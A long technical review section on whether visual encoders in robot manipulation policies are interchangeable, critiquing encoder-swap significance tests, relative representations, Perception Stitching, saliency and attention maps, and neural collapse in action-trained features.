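The results fit equally well with a narrower reading, in which the encoder lacks only what the new task adds. In all three pairs in the table, the new task requires roughly what the old one did, plus something more. Nut Assembly, for example, involves a round nut as well as the square one. The researchers added a round nut to the scenes of the square-nut task to make the two tasks look alike, but tracking it did not help with that task. The exchange could therefore fail because of the round nut alone, even if both encoders represent the square nut in the same way. Testing the Nut Assembly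 encoder on the square-nut task would help settle this, but the paper reports only the opposite exchange.

Two tasks with the same objects also produce slightly different images. If a robot only reaches for a ball, its camera never captures the ball hanging in the gripper above a bucket. So some of the drop from 1.00 to 0.00 on the real robot may come from giving the encoder images of scenes unlike any in its training data.

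### What the t values measure

The paper supports its conclusion with a significance test. Let $Y_i$ be the result of the native policy in trial $i$ and $X_i$ that of the policy with the exchanged encoder. The test averages the absolute differences $D_i=|Y_i-X_i|$ over $N$ trials and computes

$$t=\frac{\bar D-\delta}{\hat\sigma_D/\sqrt N},$$

where $\hat\sigma_D$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $\delta=0.05$ is an allowance for randomness in training. In simulation, a value above 1.66 counts as evidence that the encoders are not interchangeable. The published values run from 3.17 to 10.51, plus an infinite one for the diffusion head on the real robot, where the two policies differed in every trial.

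The absolute value causes a problem. If each result is a single success (1) or failure (0), $D_i$ is 1 whenever exactly one policy succeeds, no matter which. Two independent policies with the same success rate $p$ will differ in a share of trials equal to

$$p(1-p)+(1-p)p=2p(1-p).$$

At $p=0.5$, the expected share of trials in which the two policies' results differ is 0.5, ten times the threshold. With 150 trials, two equally good policies would get a $t$ of about 11, higher than any finite $t$ in the paper. The expected share falls below 0.05 only if both policies succeed in less than 2.6% of trials or more than 97.4%. Starting both policies from the same positions would make their results agree more often, but rarely in as many as 95% of trials.

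The published values are consistent with a calculation from the successes and failures of individual trials. For Nut Assembly with the diffusion head, 72 disagreements in 150 trials give exactly the published value of 10.51. The success rates of 0.54 and 0.35 differ by about 28 trials, so the native policy must have succeeded in about 50 of the disagreements and the exchanged policy in about 22, but the test counts all 72 as evidence against interchangeability.

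The raw gaps are better evidence. If the two policies were equally good, the 72 disagreements should split about evenly, but a lead of 28 is more than three standard deviations from that. The same calculation gives at least as strong a result for the other simulated comparisons, so chance in the trials doesn't explain the gaps. Chance in training might still explain some of them, because the 150 trials come from the three best saved versions of each policy and the paper reports no repeated runs with other seeds.

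### The missing control

The exchanged encoder learned on a different task from the native one, and it was also frozen before its action head began training, whereas the native encoder trained jointly with its head. Freezing the native encoder $f_1$ and training a new head on it for the same task would separate these effects. *Feature Extractor or Decision Maker* doesn't include this control, nor does it test an encoder trained on the same task with a different seed.

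This control can matter a good deal, because retraining on top of frozen layers can lower performance even when those layers were trained on the same task. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues trained eight-layer networks to recognise 500 categories of ImageNet photographs. They then froze the first few layers of a network, reset the rest to random weights and trained it again on the same photographs. With one or two frozen layers, the network did as well as before. With three to six it did worse, especially with four or five. Neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during joint training, and the new upper layers could not relearn that adaptation on their own.

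Yosinski and colleagues also froze layers from a network trained on 500 other categories, which is close to what Visual Alignment Testing does. Accuracy fell further than in the control, and comparing the two let them divide the loss between its two causes. In the middle layers, most of the loss came from separating layers that had trained together. In the sixth and seventh layers, most of it came from features specific to the old categories.

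Yun, Won and Moon (2026), in *NPU Offloading of a Frozen Visual Encoder for Robot Policy Training*, ran the control on a visuomotor policy as part of an effort to save energy by running a frozen encoder on a low-power chip. They trained a policy end-to-end to pass a cube between two simulated robot hands, froze its encoder (a ResNet-18 followed by four transformer layers) and trained a new action head on the same 50 demonstrations. In their baseline, which ran entirely on an ordinary graphics processor, the new policies succeeded in 93.3% of 900 trials. The original policy had succeeded in all ten of its trials, too few to tell whether freezing lowered the success rate. But the result shows that freezing alone doesn't always cause a large loss, such as the fall from 0.36 to 0.10 on Pick Place. The difference between tasks probably explains much of the gap in Visual Alignment Testing, though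 nobody has run the control on those tasks.

### Pretrained encoders with new action heads

The same paper used the lenient test on pretrained encoders. The researchers froze four of them, trained new action heads on each and compared the results with end-to-end training. Each task had 200 demonstrations. VIP, one of the four, learned from the same first-person videos as R3M, but its loss makes the distances between features reflect progress towards a goal.

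| Task | ImageNet | R3M | MVP | VIP | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.96 |
| Stack | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| Square | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| PushT | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

*Averages over four kinds of action head, from Feature Extractor or Decision Maker. The figures are success rates except for PushT, in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target and the score is the share of the target covered.*

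End-to-end training did best on every task. The paper reports an average gap of 42%, but the averages in its table give 39 percentage points, or 28 without VIP, which did badly on every task. The gap was smallest on Can, where the ImageNet encoder did almost as well, and much larger on tasks that need more precise contact. In contrast, the early comparisons favoured frozen encoders, but most of them used fewer demonstrations and weaker networks trained from scratch.

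The encoders differed in more than their training. The end-to-end encoder was a ResNet-18 with a spatial softmax, a layer that by itself improved Chen, Hu and colleagues' policies, while the pretrained encoders kept their original designs. The pretrained encoders also received small crops, 76 pixels wide on these Robomimic-style tasks, enlarged to the 224 pixels they were built for. Both differences probably put the pretrained encoders at a disadvantage, and fine-tuning later recovered most of the lost performance.

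The pretrained encoders' scores again vary widely. R3M and VIP were trained on the same video collection, but R3M scored 0.61 on Stack and VIP scored 0.05.

The near-tie on Can doesn't show that the features are similar, because the new head adapts to whatever it receives. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found a similar problem in image classifiers. They connected a layer of one ResNet to a layer of another through a small trained convolution, a technique called stitching. Accuracy could be high even when they fed a late layer of one network into a much earlier layer of the other. They suspect that the trained connection produces features that happen to lead to the right answer, rather than the ones the receiving network normally gets. Success with a trained connection is therefore weaker evidence of similar features than success without one.

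### Relative representations

The strict test avoids this problem, but it also fails encoders that differ only by a rotation of the feature space. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, proposed a way to remove such differences before the features reach the next part of the network. They choose a fixed set of images $A_1,\dots,A_m$, called anchors, and describe every other image by how similar it is to each of them:

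$$r(I)=\big(\cos(g(I),g(A_1)),\;\dots,\;\cos(g(I),g(A_m))\big),$$

where $g$ is the encoder and $\cos$ is cosine similarity. If $Q$ is a rotation or reflection, $Q^{\top}Q$ is the identity matrix and $Q$ leaves lengths unchanged, so

$$\cos(Qu,Qv)=\frac{u^{\top}Q^{\top}Qv}{\lVert Qu\rVert\,\lVert Qv\rVert}=\frac{u^{\top}v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}=\cos(u,v).$$

Multiplying all the features by the same positive number also cancels out. The method relies on a normalisation layer to centre the features first, because adding a constant does not cancel out.

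For a mug at $x=3$, $y=4$, the two encoders that output its position as $(x,y)$ and $(y,x)$ give $(3,4)$ and $(4,3)$. Suppose the mug is at $(1,0)$ in one anchor image and $(0,1)$ in another. The first encoder's output for the mug has cosine similarities of $3/5$ and $4/5$ to its outputs for the anchors. The second encoder swaps the anchors' coordinates too, so its similarities are the same. An action head trained on these two numbers would work with either encoder.

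A drawback of the method is that the cosine ignores length, so a mug at $(6,8)$ gets the same description as one at $(3,4)$. Encoders with hundreds of features can learn to compensate for this. In Moschella and colleagues' image-recognition tests, the relative form usually lost less than half a point, and at most about two points.

Their experiments suggest that networks differing only in their random seed often learn representations that are close to rotations of one another. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on four small-image datasets. When they connected the encoder from one seed to the decoder from another, the average reconstruction error rose from 1.58 to 100.56. With relative representations, it rose only from 2.78 to 8.16.

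Moschella and colleagues also exchanged pretrained image models of different designs. A classifier built on one vision transformer scored 91.9 (on a 100-point accuracy measure) at sorting photographs into 20 broad categories. The same classifier scored 84.3 when a smaller vision transformer replaced the original encoder and 76.8 when a convolutional network did. With the 1,000 narrower categories of ImageNet, these exchanges lowered the score from 78.9 to 48.3 and 30.8, respectively. The encoders' arrangements of the photographs were evidently more similar in broad outline than in detail, and manipulation often depends on details.

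### Other seeds and tasks in simulated driving

*R3L* tests whether encoders can be exchanged between policies trained from scratch by reinforcement learning. In a racing game seen from above, end-to-end agents averaged 829 points on a green background. When the researchers connected an encoder from one seed to a controller from another, the average fell to 175. Combining encoders and controllers in the same way from agents trained with relative representations gave an average of 781.

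Those agents had trained with the anchors from the start, which might have made their features more alike than usual. *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* avoids this problem by using agents trained without anchors. The researchers run matching frames through both encoders and fit an affine map, a matrix multiplication plus a constant, from one encoder's features to the other's. The existing controller then receives the mapped features without further training. The average score was 822, almost the same as for the original agents. Because the researchers fit the map to match the features, not to improve the driving, Hernandez and colleagues' objection to trained connections is much weaker here.

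The affine map also worked between some tasks. An encoder from the standard driving task scored 764 with a controller trained to drive slowly, compared with 996 for end-to-end agents on that task. With a controller whose steering and pedal commands were in a different order, it scored 846, compared with 879 for end-to-end agents. All these driving tasks depend on the same things, chiefly the car and the edges of the road, whereas an encoder that has learned only about the square nut lacks information that Nut Assembly needs. This difference may explain the apparently opposite result from Visual Alignment Testing. Together, the results suggest that encoders trained on different tasks converge to the extent that the tasks need the same information.

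The map worked much less well in a game about landing a spacecraft. End-to-end agents scored 221 on a white background, while agents with exchanged encoders scored −413 without the map and 19 with it. The researchers suspect that even small mismatches in the features cause crashes. Inserting a peg or placing a nut may well be more like landing than driving in this respect.

### Perception Stitching

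Jian, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Stitching*, applied relative representations to robot manipulation. Their policies normally use two cameras, each with its own ResNet-18 encoder trained from scratch. In one experiment, policy A learned with a camera on the robot's hand and another in front of the table, and policy B learned with a close-up camera and another at the side. Jian and colleagues then combined A's hand-camera encoder and action head with B's side-camera encoder, and tested the combined policy without further training. In other experiments, they altered the camera images by masking part of them, zooming in, blurring, adding noise, imitating a fisheye lens or changing the lighting.

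The anchors have to show the same moments to both policies, although the cameras differ. Jian and colleagues grouped the images from A's 200 demonstrations into 256 clusters and took the image nearest the centre of each. They then replayed the same robot motions in front of B's cameras and used the images from the same moments as B's anchors. They also added a loss that penalises correlations between features:

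$$\mathcal L_{\text{dis}}=\frac{1}{Z(Z-1)}\sum_{k\neq l}\lvert\mathrm{cov}(z_k,z_l)\rvert,$$

where $z_k$ and $z_l$ are two of the encoder's $Z=256$ features.

| Task | Policy A, no exchange | Exchange, no alignment | Exchange, anchors only | Exchange, anchors and extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a cube | 70.6 | 33.0 | 93.3 | 97.4 |
| Lift a cube | 45.8 | 18.9 | 85.4 | 91.3 |
| Move a can | 38.4 | 12.4 | 54.2 | 76.2 |
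| Stack two cubes | 27.2 | 7.4 | 32.3 | 91.1 |
| Open a door | 26.5 | 3.6 | 26.9 | 60.1 |

*Success rates in percent with the new combination of cameras, averaged over seven kinds of visual change, from Jian and colleagues.*

Every original policy had reached 100% with its own cameras. Exchanging encoders without alignment did worse than giving the unchanged policy A images from the wrong camera. An encoder trained for the right camera is evidently of little use to a head that learned from features arranged differently. On a real robot, the unaligned policies never succeeded, while the aligned ones succeeded in 100% of trials at reaching, 85% at pushing, 80% at lifting and 45% at stacking, with 20 trials of each task.

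The column for anchors alone is the most informative about convergence. If encoders for different cameras differed only by a rotation and a change of scale, anchors should make them fully interchangeable. Anchors nearly achieve this for pushing and lifting, but not for stacking or opening a door. Jian and colleagues plotted the unaligned features of two encoders in three dimensions and saw roughly the same shape, but rotated. The plot shows only the three directions in which the features vary most, so the finer differences that matter for stacking could lie in the others.

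The extra loss closes most of the remaining gap by changing what the encoders learn. Separately trained encoders can become compatible with this loss, but that doesn't show that ordinary encoders become compatible by themselves. The result also depends on the number of anchors and how closely they match. For stacking, success averaged 92.6% with 256 anchors, 47.6% with 128 and 3.3% with 64 (over six of the seven visual changes). It fell to 31.6% when the replayed motions strayed by up to 3 cm, so that the anchors no longer quite matched.

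Both policies in each pair learned the same task, and B's demonstrations were replays of A's motions. The exchange also left one camera's encoder and the robot's proprioception in place, so the result depends partly on how much a policy relies on the replaced encoder. Jian and colleagues also ran a version in which the replaced encoder had received only black images during training, so the head had learned to give it little weight. Without alignment, policies with exchanged encoders then succeeded in 49.8% of trials across the five tasks, compared with about 15% in the main experiment.

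To see why the aligned policies did better, Jian and colleagues made attention maps with Grad-CAM. They took the gradient of the demonstrated action's log-likelihood with respect to each feature map $A^k$ in the last convolutional layer, then averaged it over all positions to get a weight $\alpha_k$. The attention map is the positive part of $\sum_k\alpha_kA^k$. In the lifting task, the aligned policy's map highlighted the cube in the hand camera's view and the gripper in the side view. The unaligned policy's map highlighted bare table and the edges of the picture.

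These maps are limited evidence about the encoders because the gradient passes through the action head. A head that receives unfamiliar features can produce a strange map even if the encoder is fine. The hand-camera view suggests that this happened, since its encoder and the action head came from the same policy, which had worked perfectly before the exchange.

### Putting R3M in the place of an encoder trained from scratch

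None of these experiments takes an action head trained with a from-scratch encoder and connects it to R3M without changing the head. *Feature Extractor or Decision Maker* trains a new head for every frozen encoder, and Jian and colleagues exchange only encoders that were trained on robot demonstrations. *R3L* lists large pretrained vision models as a direction for future work. *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* (2026) attaches four vision encoders to the frozen backbones of vision-language-action models, but it tests which encoder works best with each size of backbone.

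The affine map makes the missing experiment fairly easy to run. R3M and the scratch encoder can process the same camera images, so getting matching frames wouldn't require replaying any motions. Researchers could fit the map from R3M's features to the scratch encoder's on some demonstrations, check the fit on others, and then run the policy with the mapped features. Swapping in an encoder trained from a second seed would show how much any exchange lowers the success rate, and swapping in one with random weights would show how much a fitted map can achieve with untrained features.

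If the policy still worked, R3M's features would contain what the scratch encoder passes to the policy head, in a form that a linear map can extract. The two encoders could still differ greatly, because R3M might represent many other things that the map discards. Fitting a map from the scratch encoder's features to R3M's would test for that.

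## Which image regions each encoder responds to

An exchange experiment can show that one encoder fails in another's place, but not which parts of the image that encoder responds to. Saliency maps are meant to show this, but they depend heavily on which network output the researcher chooses, and several studies of robot encoders don't report which one they used.

### Grad-CAM, FullGrad and attention maps

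Jian and colleagues' Grad-CAM maps started from the likelihood of an action, but the method accepts any number $y$ that the network computes. In an image classifier, this is usually the score for a category such as "dog". For the feature maps $A^1,\dots,A^K$ of a late convolutional layer, each with $Z$ cells, the formula is

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad M_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\sum_k\alpha_kA^k_{ij}\Big).$$

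The weight $\alpha_k$ is the average effect on $y$ of a small increase in map $k$. The saliency map is $M$ enlarged to the size of the image.

Suppose a scene contains a mug, a box and a bare wall. One channel responds only to the mug, with activations (4, 0, 0), and another only to the box, with (0, 4, 0). Let $y$ be the gripper's movement to the left, which the mug channel increases (weight 1) and the box channel reduces (weight −1). The weighted sum is (4, −4, 0), and dropping the negative value leaves (4, 0, 0). The box affects the movement as much as the mug does but is missing from the map. If $y$ were the movement to the right, only the box would appear. Dropping negative values makes sense for a category score, but for an action they mark regions that push the movement in the opposite direction.

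A frozen encoder has no action to explain until someone attaches an action head, so $y$ has to be one of its features or some combination of them. In a ResNet with average pooling, each output feature is the mean of one final map:

$$z_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}.$$

Choosing $y=z_k$ makes $\alpha_k=1/Z$ and every other weight zero, so the saliency map is channel $k$'s feature map, one of 2,048 in a ResNet-50. Choosing the sum of all the features adds all the maps together. Neither choice involves a robot task, whereas a saliency map for a policy's predicted action depends on the action head as well as the encoder. The two kinds of map are therefore not directly comparable, even if the same software drew both.

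FullGrad uses every layer instead of one. If a network consists only of linear layers and ReLUs (units that replace negative values with zero), its output splits exactly into contributions from the pixels $x_p$ and from the biases $b$, the constants that the layers add:

$$y=\sum_p x_p\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_p}+\sum_b b\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial b}.$$

For a single unit $y=\max(0,2x-1)$ at $x=3$, the output splits into the input times its gradient plus the bias times its gradient, $5=3\cdot2+(-1)\cdot1$. FullGrad places each contribution where it arises in the image or in a feature map, takes absolute values, rescales them and adds them up. Because it takes absolute values, regions that lower the output also appear.

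Attention maps show the weights that a transformer layer assigns to image patches, and they don't require a gradient or a choice of $y$. A patch with a large weight can still have little effect on the output if the vector it contributes is small or later layers make little use of it. By the last block, each patch token also contains information from other parts of the image, so the map doesn't show exactly where the information came from.

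### Different tasks, different regions

*Feature Extractor or Decision Maker* uses FullGrad to compare end-to-end encoders with one another and with frozen ones. It presents the results as maps of the encoders but doesn't specify which output the gradient comes from.

The clearest result is that, given the same image, the encoder trained to reach for a box of Spam responded mainly to the Spam, while the encoder trained to reach for a mug responded to the mugs. On the real robot, the encoder trained to put a ball in a bucket responded to the bucket only after the robot had picked up the ball. The encoder trained only to reach for the ball responded across the whole scene.

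These encoders had the same architecture, so their maps probably differ because they learned different actions. No single frozen encoder could match both the Spam map and the mug map. Visual Alignment Testing also found a difference between these encoders. The maps alone would not show whether the mug encoder lacks features for the Spam or has features that its action head does not use.

The paper bases a similar argument on a policy trained on three tasks, with one shared encoder and a separate action head for each task. The policy's gradient maps highlighted different regions for different tasks. But a shared encoder that receives only the image computes the same features from a given image whichever head is attached, so the maps must differ because the images differ or because the gradient passes through different heads.

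The end-to-end encoder for the square-nut task responded to the centre of the nut and to the peg. The pretrained ImageNet, R3M and VIP encoders responded too weakly to these objects. The ImageNet encoder tended to respond to large objects, which the researchers suggest is why it did better than the other frozen encoders. VIP's maps were inconsistent. The researchers left out MVP because their method doesn't apply to transformers.

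This comparison is less reliable because the architectures differ. The end-to-end encoder ends with a spatial softmax, which alone can make a gradient-based map look more compact. It also uses group normalisation, which rescales the features separately for each image, so FullGrad's contributions don't necessarily add up to the output. They do add up in a frozen ResNet with ordinary batch normalisation, because the scaling is fixed. The maps are also selected examples, with no score over many frames.

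A frozen encoder has a further disadvantage in any such comparison because it receives no information about the task. The robot's need for the nut can't make R3M respond more to it than to the rest of the table. The maps would therefore differ somewhat even if both encoders represented the nut equally well.

### Manipulation centricity

In *Robots Pre-train Robots*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) scored each encoder instead of relying on selected pictures. They used a segmentation model and some manual marking to outline the robot's gripper or hand and the task's objects in demonstration videos from 20 simulated tasks. They then computed a Grad-CAM map for each frame, converted it into a mask and measured the mask's overlap with the outlined regions using the Jaccard index. They call the average over all frames the encoder's manipulation centricity.

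The correlation between the score and the success of policies trained on the frozen encoders was 0.93. The paper names six pretrained encoders, including R3M, MVP and VC-1, and with six points the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.48 to 0.99. The correlation was also positive within each of the four sets of tasks, though its strength varied.

Jiang and colleagues don't say which output they used to compute their maps. Their software library uses the largest output by default. If they kept that default, the map for R3M, a ResNet-50 with average pooling, would show only one channel, possibly a different one in each frame. The score would then describe R3M's strongest feature rather than its features as a whole.

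When a vision transformer passes on only its summary token, the patch tokens leaving the last block don't affect the output, so their gradients are zero. Jiang and colleagues therefore took the gradient at another layer. They describe this layer as coming after the last attention step, where the patch gradients would still be zero, so they probably mean the layer just before that step. Either way, the maps for MVP and VC-1 come from a different kind of layer than the map for R3M.

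The conversion to a mask also affects what the score measures, because every pixel with a value of at least 2 on a scale from 0 to 255 counts as highlighted. If the robot and the objects cover 20% of the image and the map is faintly positive everywhere, the score is 0.2, regardless of where the response is strongest. A high score requires a map that is almost exactly zero over most of the background.

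When Jiang and colleagues retrained R3M on DROID, the collection of robot-arm recordings, its score rose, and its maps covered the gripper and objects better. Their own encoder, MCR, scored highest. Its training on DROID includes predicting the robot's actions and matching each image to the robot's movements at that moment. The retrained R3M did worse than the original on tasks with a many-fingered hand, probably because every robot in DROID has a simple gripper.

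MCR is still a pretrained encoder, since it was frozen before policy training. Jiang and colleagues also trained a policy from scratch, using Hansen and colleagues' method, but they appear not to have measured its encoder's manipulation centricity. That policy averages 85.0% success on the ten MetaWorld tasks, compared with 57.0% for R3M, but 24.7% on the three Robomimic tasks, compared with 53.3% for R3M. If manipulation centricity accounts for success in general, the encoder trained from scratch should score higher than R3M in MetaWorld and lower in Robomimic.

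### How far to trust the maps

Selected maps can support almost any ranking of the encoders, because a map that covers the right object is easy to accept as an explanation and the maps can be interpreted in many ways. Jiang and colleagues treat MVP's response to the bare table as a fault, but when MCR's map covers a part of the scene with no object, they suggest that it marks the best path for the gripper. In a real-robot task, they say MVP and VC-1 respond too much to irrelevant items such as the pot, even though the robot has to move that pot to a stove.

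A basic check is to replace the trained weights with random ones and draw the map again. If the map hardly changes, it reflects the image and the architecture rather than anything the encoder learned. This could easily happen in robot scenes, because even random convolutional filters respond to edges, and on a plain table most of the edges belong to the gripper and the objects. Neither *Feature Extractor or Decision Maker* nor Jiang and colleagues report this check.

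Different methods can also give conflicting results for the same encoder. *Video2Act* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents Grad-CAM maps for a task in which a robot passes a block from one hand to the other. The gradients came from each model's own feature response, not from an action. The maps for DINOv2 and SigLIP were diffuse and shifted irregularly between frames, while those for a video generator stayed on the block, even when the camera moved with the robot's wrist. Yet Oquab and colleagues' analysis of DINOv2's patch tokens had separated objects cleanly from the background. DINOv2 can evidently contain object features without producing an object-shaped Grad-CAM map, so a diffuse map for R3M doesn't prove that R3M lacks object features.

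Mattes, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *SIR*, got a similar result with a ResNet-18 that they fine-tuned as part of a policy. As the robot closed a drawer, the highlighted region moved between the arm, the gripper and the drawer or counter, and over the whole attempt it covered nearly the entire image. They concluded that such maps were too imprecise to explain the policy, which succeeded in 85.5% of trials on this task. Their evidence is four frames from one task, and again they don't name the output that the maps were computed for. A region that follows a moving arm will also cover much of the image over time, even if each frame's map is precise.

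### Changing the image

It is more direct to alter part of the image and measure how much the action changes. If $\pi$ is the whole policy, $s$ the robot's state and $I_R$ the image with region $R$ altered, the effect of the region is

$$\Delta_R=\lVert \pi(I,s)-\pi(I_R,s)\rVert .$$

Changing part of the image and measuring how much the policy's action changes works for any architecture, needs no gradient and gives results in the same units for every encoder, such as centimetres of gripper movement. If the policy generates actions from random noise, the noise must be the same for the original and changed images. Covering an object with a grey square can disturb a policy just because grey squares never appeared in training, so moving or recolouring the object in a simulator is a better test. There appears to be no published comparison of this kind between an encoder trained from scratch and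 R3M, VC-1 or DINOv2.

Mattes and colleagues built a policy that learns which parts of the scene to discard. It represents the robot and each object by the features and position of an image crop. A trained module keeps a few of these items and discards the rest before the network combines them. The discarded items can't affect the action, whereas a saliency map can't guarantee this for the regions it marks as unimportant.

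In a task that involves closing a cabinet or microwave door, one version of the policy kept almost no image crops except those of the robot and its gripper. It succeeded in 65.5% of trials, compared with 60.0% for a version that usually kept the cabinet and microwave. In the drawer task, a policy that succeeded in about 81% of trials kept the drawer only 11% of the time. Mattes and colleagues conclude that the demonstrations vary so little that a nearly fixed movement often works. However, the crops are rectangular, so a crop of the robot may also include part of the door behind it, and the policy may have had some view of its target.

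For a policy like this, an accurate map would centre on the arm rather than the drawer, so a map's overlap with task objects does not measure how faithful it is. For the same reason, an encoder trained from scratch on repetitive demonstrations may not respond to the object at all.

### A missing cue or a missing way to select it

Poor results with a frozen encoder, such as R3M's on the peg's quarter turns, can mean that the cue is missing or that the action head can't pick it out. *Attentive Feature Aggregation* tests the second possibility by keeping the encoder frozen and adding a small attention layer. If $f_p$ is the feature vector for patch $p$, the layer outputs

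$$\sum_p w_p\,W_Vf_p,\qquad w_p=\frac{e^{\,q\cdot W_Kf_p/\sqrt d}}{\sum_{p'}e^{\,q\cdot W_Kf_{p'}/\sqrt d}},$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors being compared. The query $q$ and the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ learn from the action error. The layer can thus learn which patches to use, but it can't add anything to the features themselves.

The researchers tested 14 frozen encoders on ten MetaWorld tasks with 25 demonstrations each. In familiar scenes, the layer raised the average success rate only from 63.1% to 66.4%. It helped much more with new lighting or table textures, tripling the success rate for some encoders, including VC-1 and VIP. R3M was among the few exceptions.

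A real robot with a frozen DINOv3 encoder was tested on putting a small box into a tin. Without the attention layer, the policy's success rate was 87.5%, but it fell to 17.5% when other objects lay on the table. With the attention layer, the rates were 85.0% and 75.0%. These rates count partial completion and come from 20 trials per condition. Both policies used the same encoder weights and no demonstration contained distractor objects, so DINOv3's features must already have contained what the robot needed.

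The new layer concentrated attention on the robot and the task's objects, so a frozen encoder's attention map can become much more like that of a task-specific encoder. Among the vision transformers, the share of attention on the robot and objects correlated with success in altered scenes at 0.81, while the entropy of the attention, which measures its spread, correlated with success at −0.87.

Wang and colleagues got the opposite result with the same layer. On six longer or more varied simulated tasks, a frozen ImageNet ResNet-18 with this layer almost never succeeded, and they had to fine-tune the encoder to reach 36.0% success. Selection alone was not enough there. However, their images were only 76 pixels wide, so the network ends in a 3-by-3 grid of cells. An attention layer can't select a small object if every cell covers a third of the image's width and draws on most of the scene.

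The paper's own layer, FocusPool, takes features from earlier stages of the ResNet, where the grid is finer. Its query also depends on the gripper's position and opening. The layer makes three passes over the image and adjusts the query after each of the first two. The encoder is not frozen, but when FocusPool uses features from the second stage, the policy trains only 5.8% of the weights of a full ResNet-18.

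| Pooling | First stage, 19 × 19 cells | Second stage, 10 × 10 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 8 | 23 |
| Spatial softmax | 22 | 34 |
| Attentive Feature Aggregation | 12 | 31 |
| FocusPool | 53 | 54 |

*Success rates in percent after 100 demonstrations per task, averaged over six tasks with one random seed, from Wang and colleagues. All encoders started from ImageNet weights and trained with the policy.*

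The early stages evidently contained enough detail for these tasks, but the simpler layers couldn't select it. Removing either the robot's state from the query or the repeated readings lowered success by six to eight percentage points. The relevant region changes as a task progresses, and the image alone doesn't always show which step comes next.

In the FocusPool experiments, the method of selecting features mattered more than whether the encoder was pretrained. With random starting weights, FocusPool succeeded in slightly more than 40% of trials, while spatial softmax reached only 35.7% even with ImageNet weights. Both the action error and a small extra loss shape FocusPool's maps. The extra loss guides the attention towards the gripper's next key position early in training. Without it, average success over three seeds fell from 52.7% to 46.2%.

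Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention from Action, for Action*, used separate modules to find the relevant image region and to control the robot. The first module, Seeker, learns from action prediction which image patches matter, using frozen DINOv3 features, the task and the robot's state. It crops the camera image to those patches, and a ResNet-18 policy learns from the crop. The policy succeeded in 62.6% of trials on six simulated tasks, compared with 64.2% when the simulator identified the correct object for cropping at each step. Frozen DINOv3 features thus contain enough information to locate the region a policy needs.

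However, locating the region was not enough for control. Success was 41.6% when the action head received Seeker's pooled DINOv3 features instead of a crop, and 39.1% when it received DINOv3's summary token, even though DINOv3 was fine-tuned in both versions. A pretrained encoder can distinguish the right object without providing its position or angle in a form that an action head readily learns to use from 100 demonstrations.

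The action error alone didn't produce compact regions either. Zhuang and colleagues had to trim the attention in stages, and they blended random textures into the training images because Seeker otherwise responded to irrelevant visual details early in training. They also compared the boxes from their standard version, trained with a diffusion loss, with those from versions trained with other losses. The average overlap (Jaccard index) was 0.67 for flow matching but only 0.30 for direct action prediction. All these versions used the same frozen encoder, so even with identical visual features, the regions a policy learns to use depend on how it learns to predict actions.

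## How training on actions groups images

Training on actions can also change which images get similar features from an encoder. If all images that require the same movement end up with nearly the same features, two encoders could arrange images the same way even if one started from random weights and the other from a pretrained model, and even if none of their individual features matched. Researchers first described this kind of grouping in image classifiers, where they call it neural collapse.

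### Neural collapse

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three types of convolutional network on seven standard image datasets, and kept training after the networks labelled practically every training image correctly. In the last layer before the classifier, the features of images in the same category moved closer to their mean. The category means, measured from the overall mean, approached equal lengths and equal angles from one another, with those angles as large as possible. With three categories, the means would lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart.

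Complete collapse would make separately trained networks look identical to CKA. With $C$ categories of equal size, the centred features $x_i$ and $x_j$ of two images would satisfy

$$x_i\cdot x_j=\begin{cases} r^2 & \text{same category}\\ -\dfrac{r^2}{C-1} & \text{different categories}\end{cases}$$

where $r$ is the length of the means. These dot products depend only on the labels and on $r$, and CKA ignores overall scale. Any two fully collapsed networks would therefore score 1 on the training images, whatever weights they started from, although one might need a rotation before it could replace the other.

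Real networks only approach this state. Papyan and colleagues measured it on training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) describes a ResNet-18 whose features collapse on training images but not on test images. It also reports several settings in which stronger collapse in training goes with worse test performance.

### Groups for continuous actions

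Robot actions are continuous, so Qi, Yin and Yang (2024) had to define their own classes in *Control-Oriented Clustering of Visual Latent Representation*. Their main task was push-T, in which a pusher moves a T-shaped block onto a target. For each image, they computed the target's pose relative to the block as a horizontal shift $x$, a vertical shift $y$ and a rotation $\theta$. The signs of these three numbers give $2^3=8$ goal-based classes. One class, for example, contains every image in which the block still has to move down and to the left and turn anticlockwise. They defined eight action-based classes in the same way, using the signs of the block's movement during the demonstrator's next push.

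Qi and colleagues measured collapse in three ways. Let $\mu_c$ be the mean feature vector of class $c$, measured from the overall mean, and $\sigma_c^2$ the average squared distance of the class's features from that mean. For two classes, the class-distance normalised variance is

$$\mathrm{CDNV}_{c,c'}=\frac{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_{c'}^2}{2\lVert\mu_c-\mu_{c'}\rVert^2},$$

and the reported value is the average over all pairs. Two classes with variance 1 score 0.25 if their means are 2 apart and 0.01 if they are 10 apart. STDNorm is the standard deviation of the means' lengths divided by their average length, and STDAngle is the standard deviation of the cosines between pairs of means. Complete collapse makes all three zero.

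The team trained policies end-to-end on 500 push-T demonstrations and on 1,000 demonstrations of stacking one block on another. All three measures fell during training with both sets of classes. In Lunar Lander, a game whose four discrete actions served directly as classes, the measures came close to zero. They also fell for push-T policies with a recurrent action head, even though those policies performed badly, so clustered features don't guarantee a good policy.

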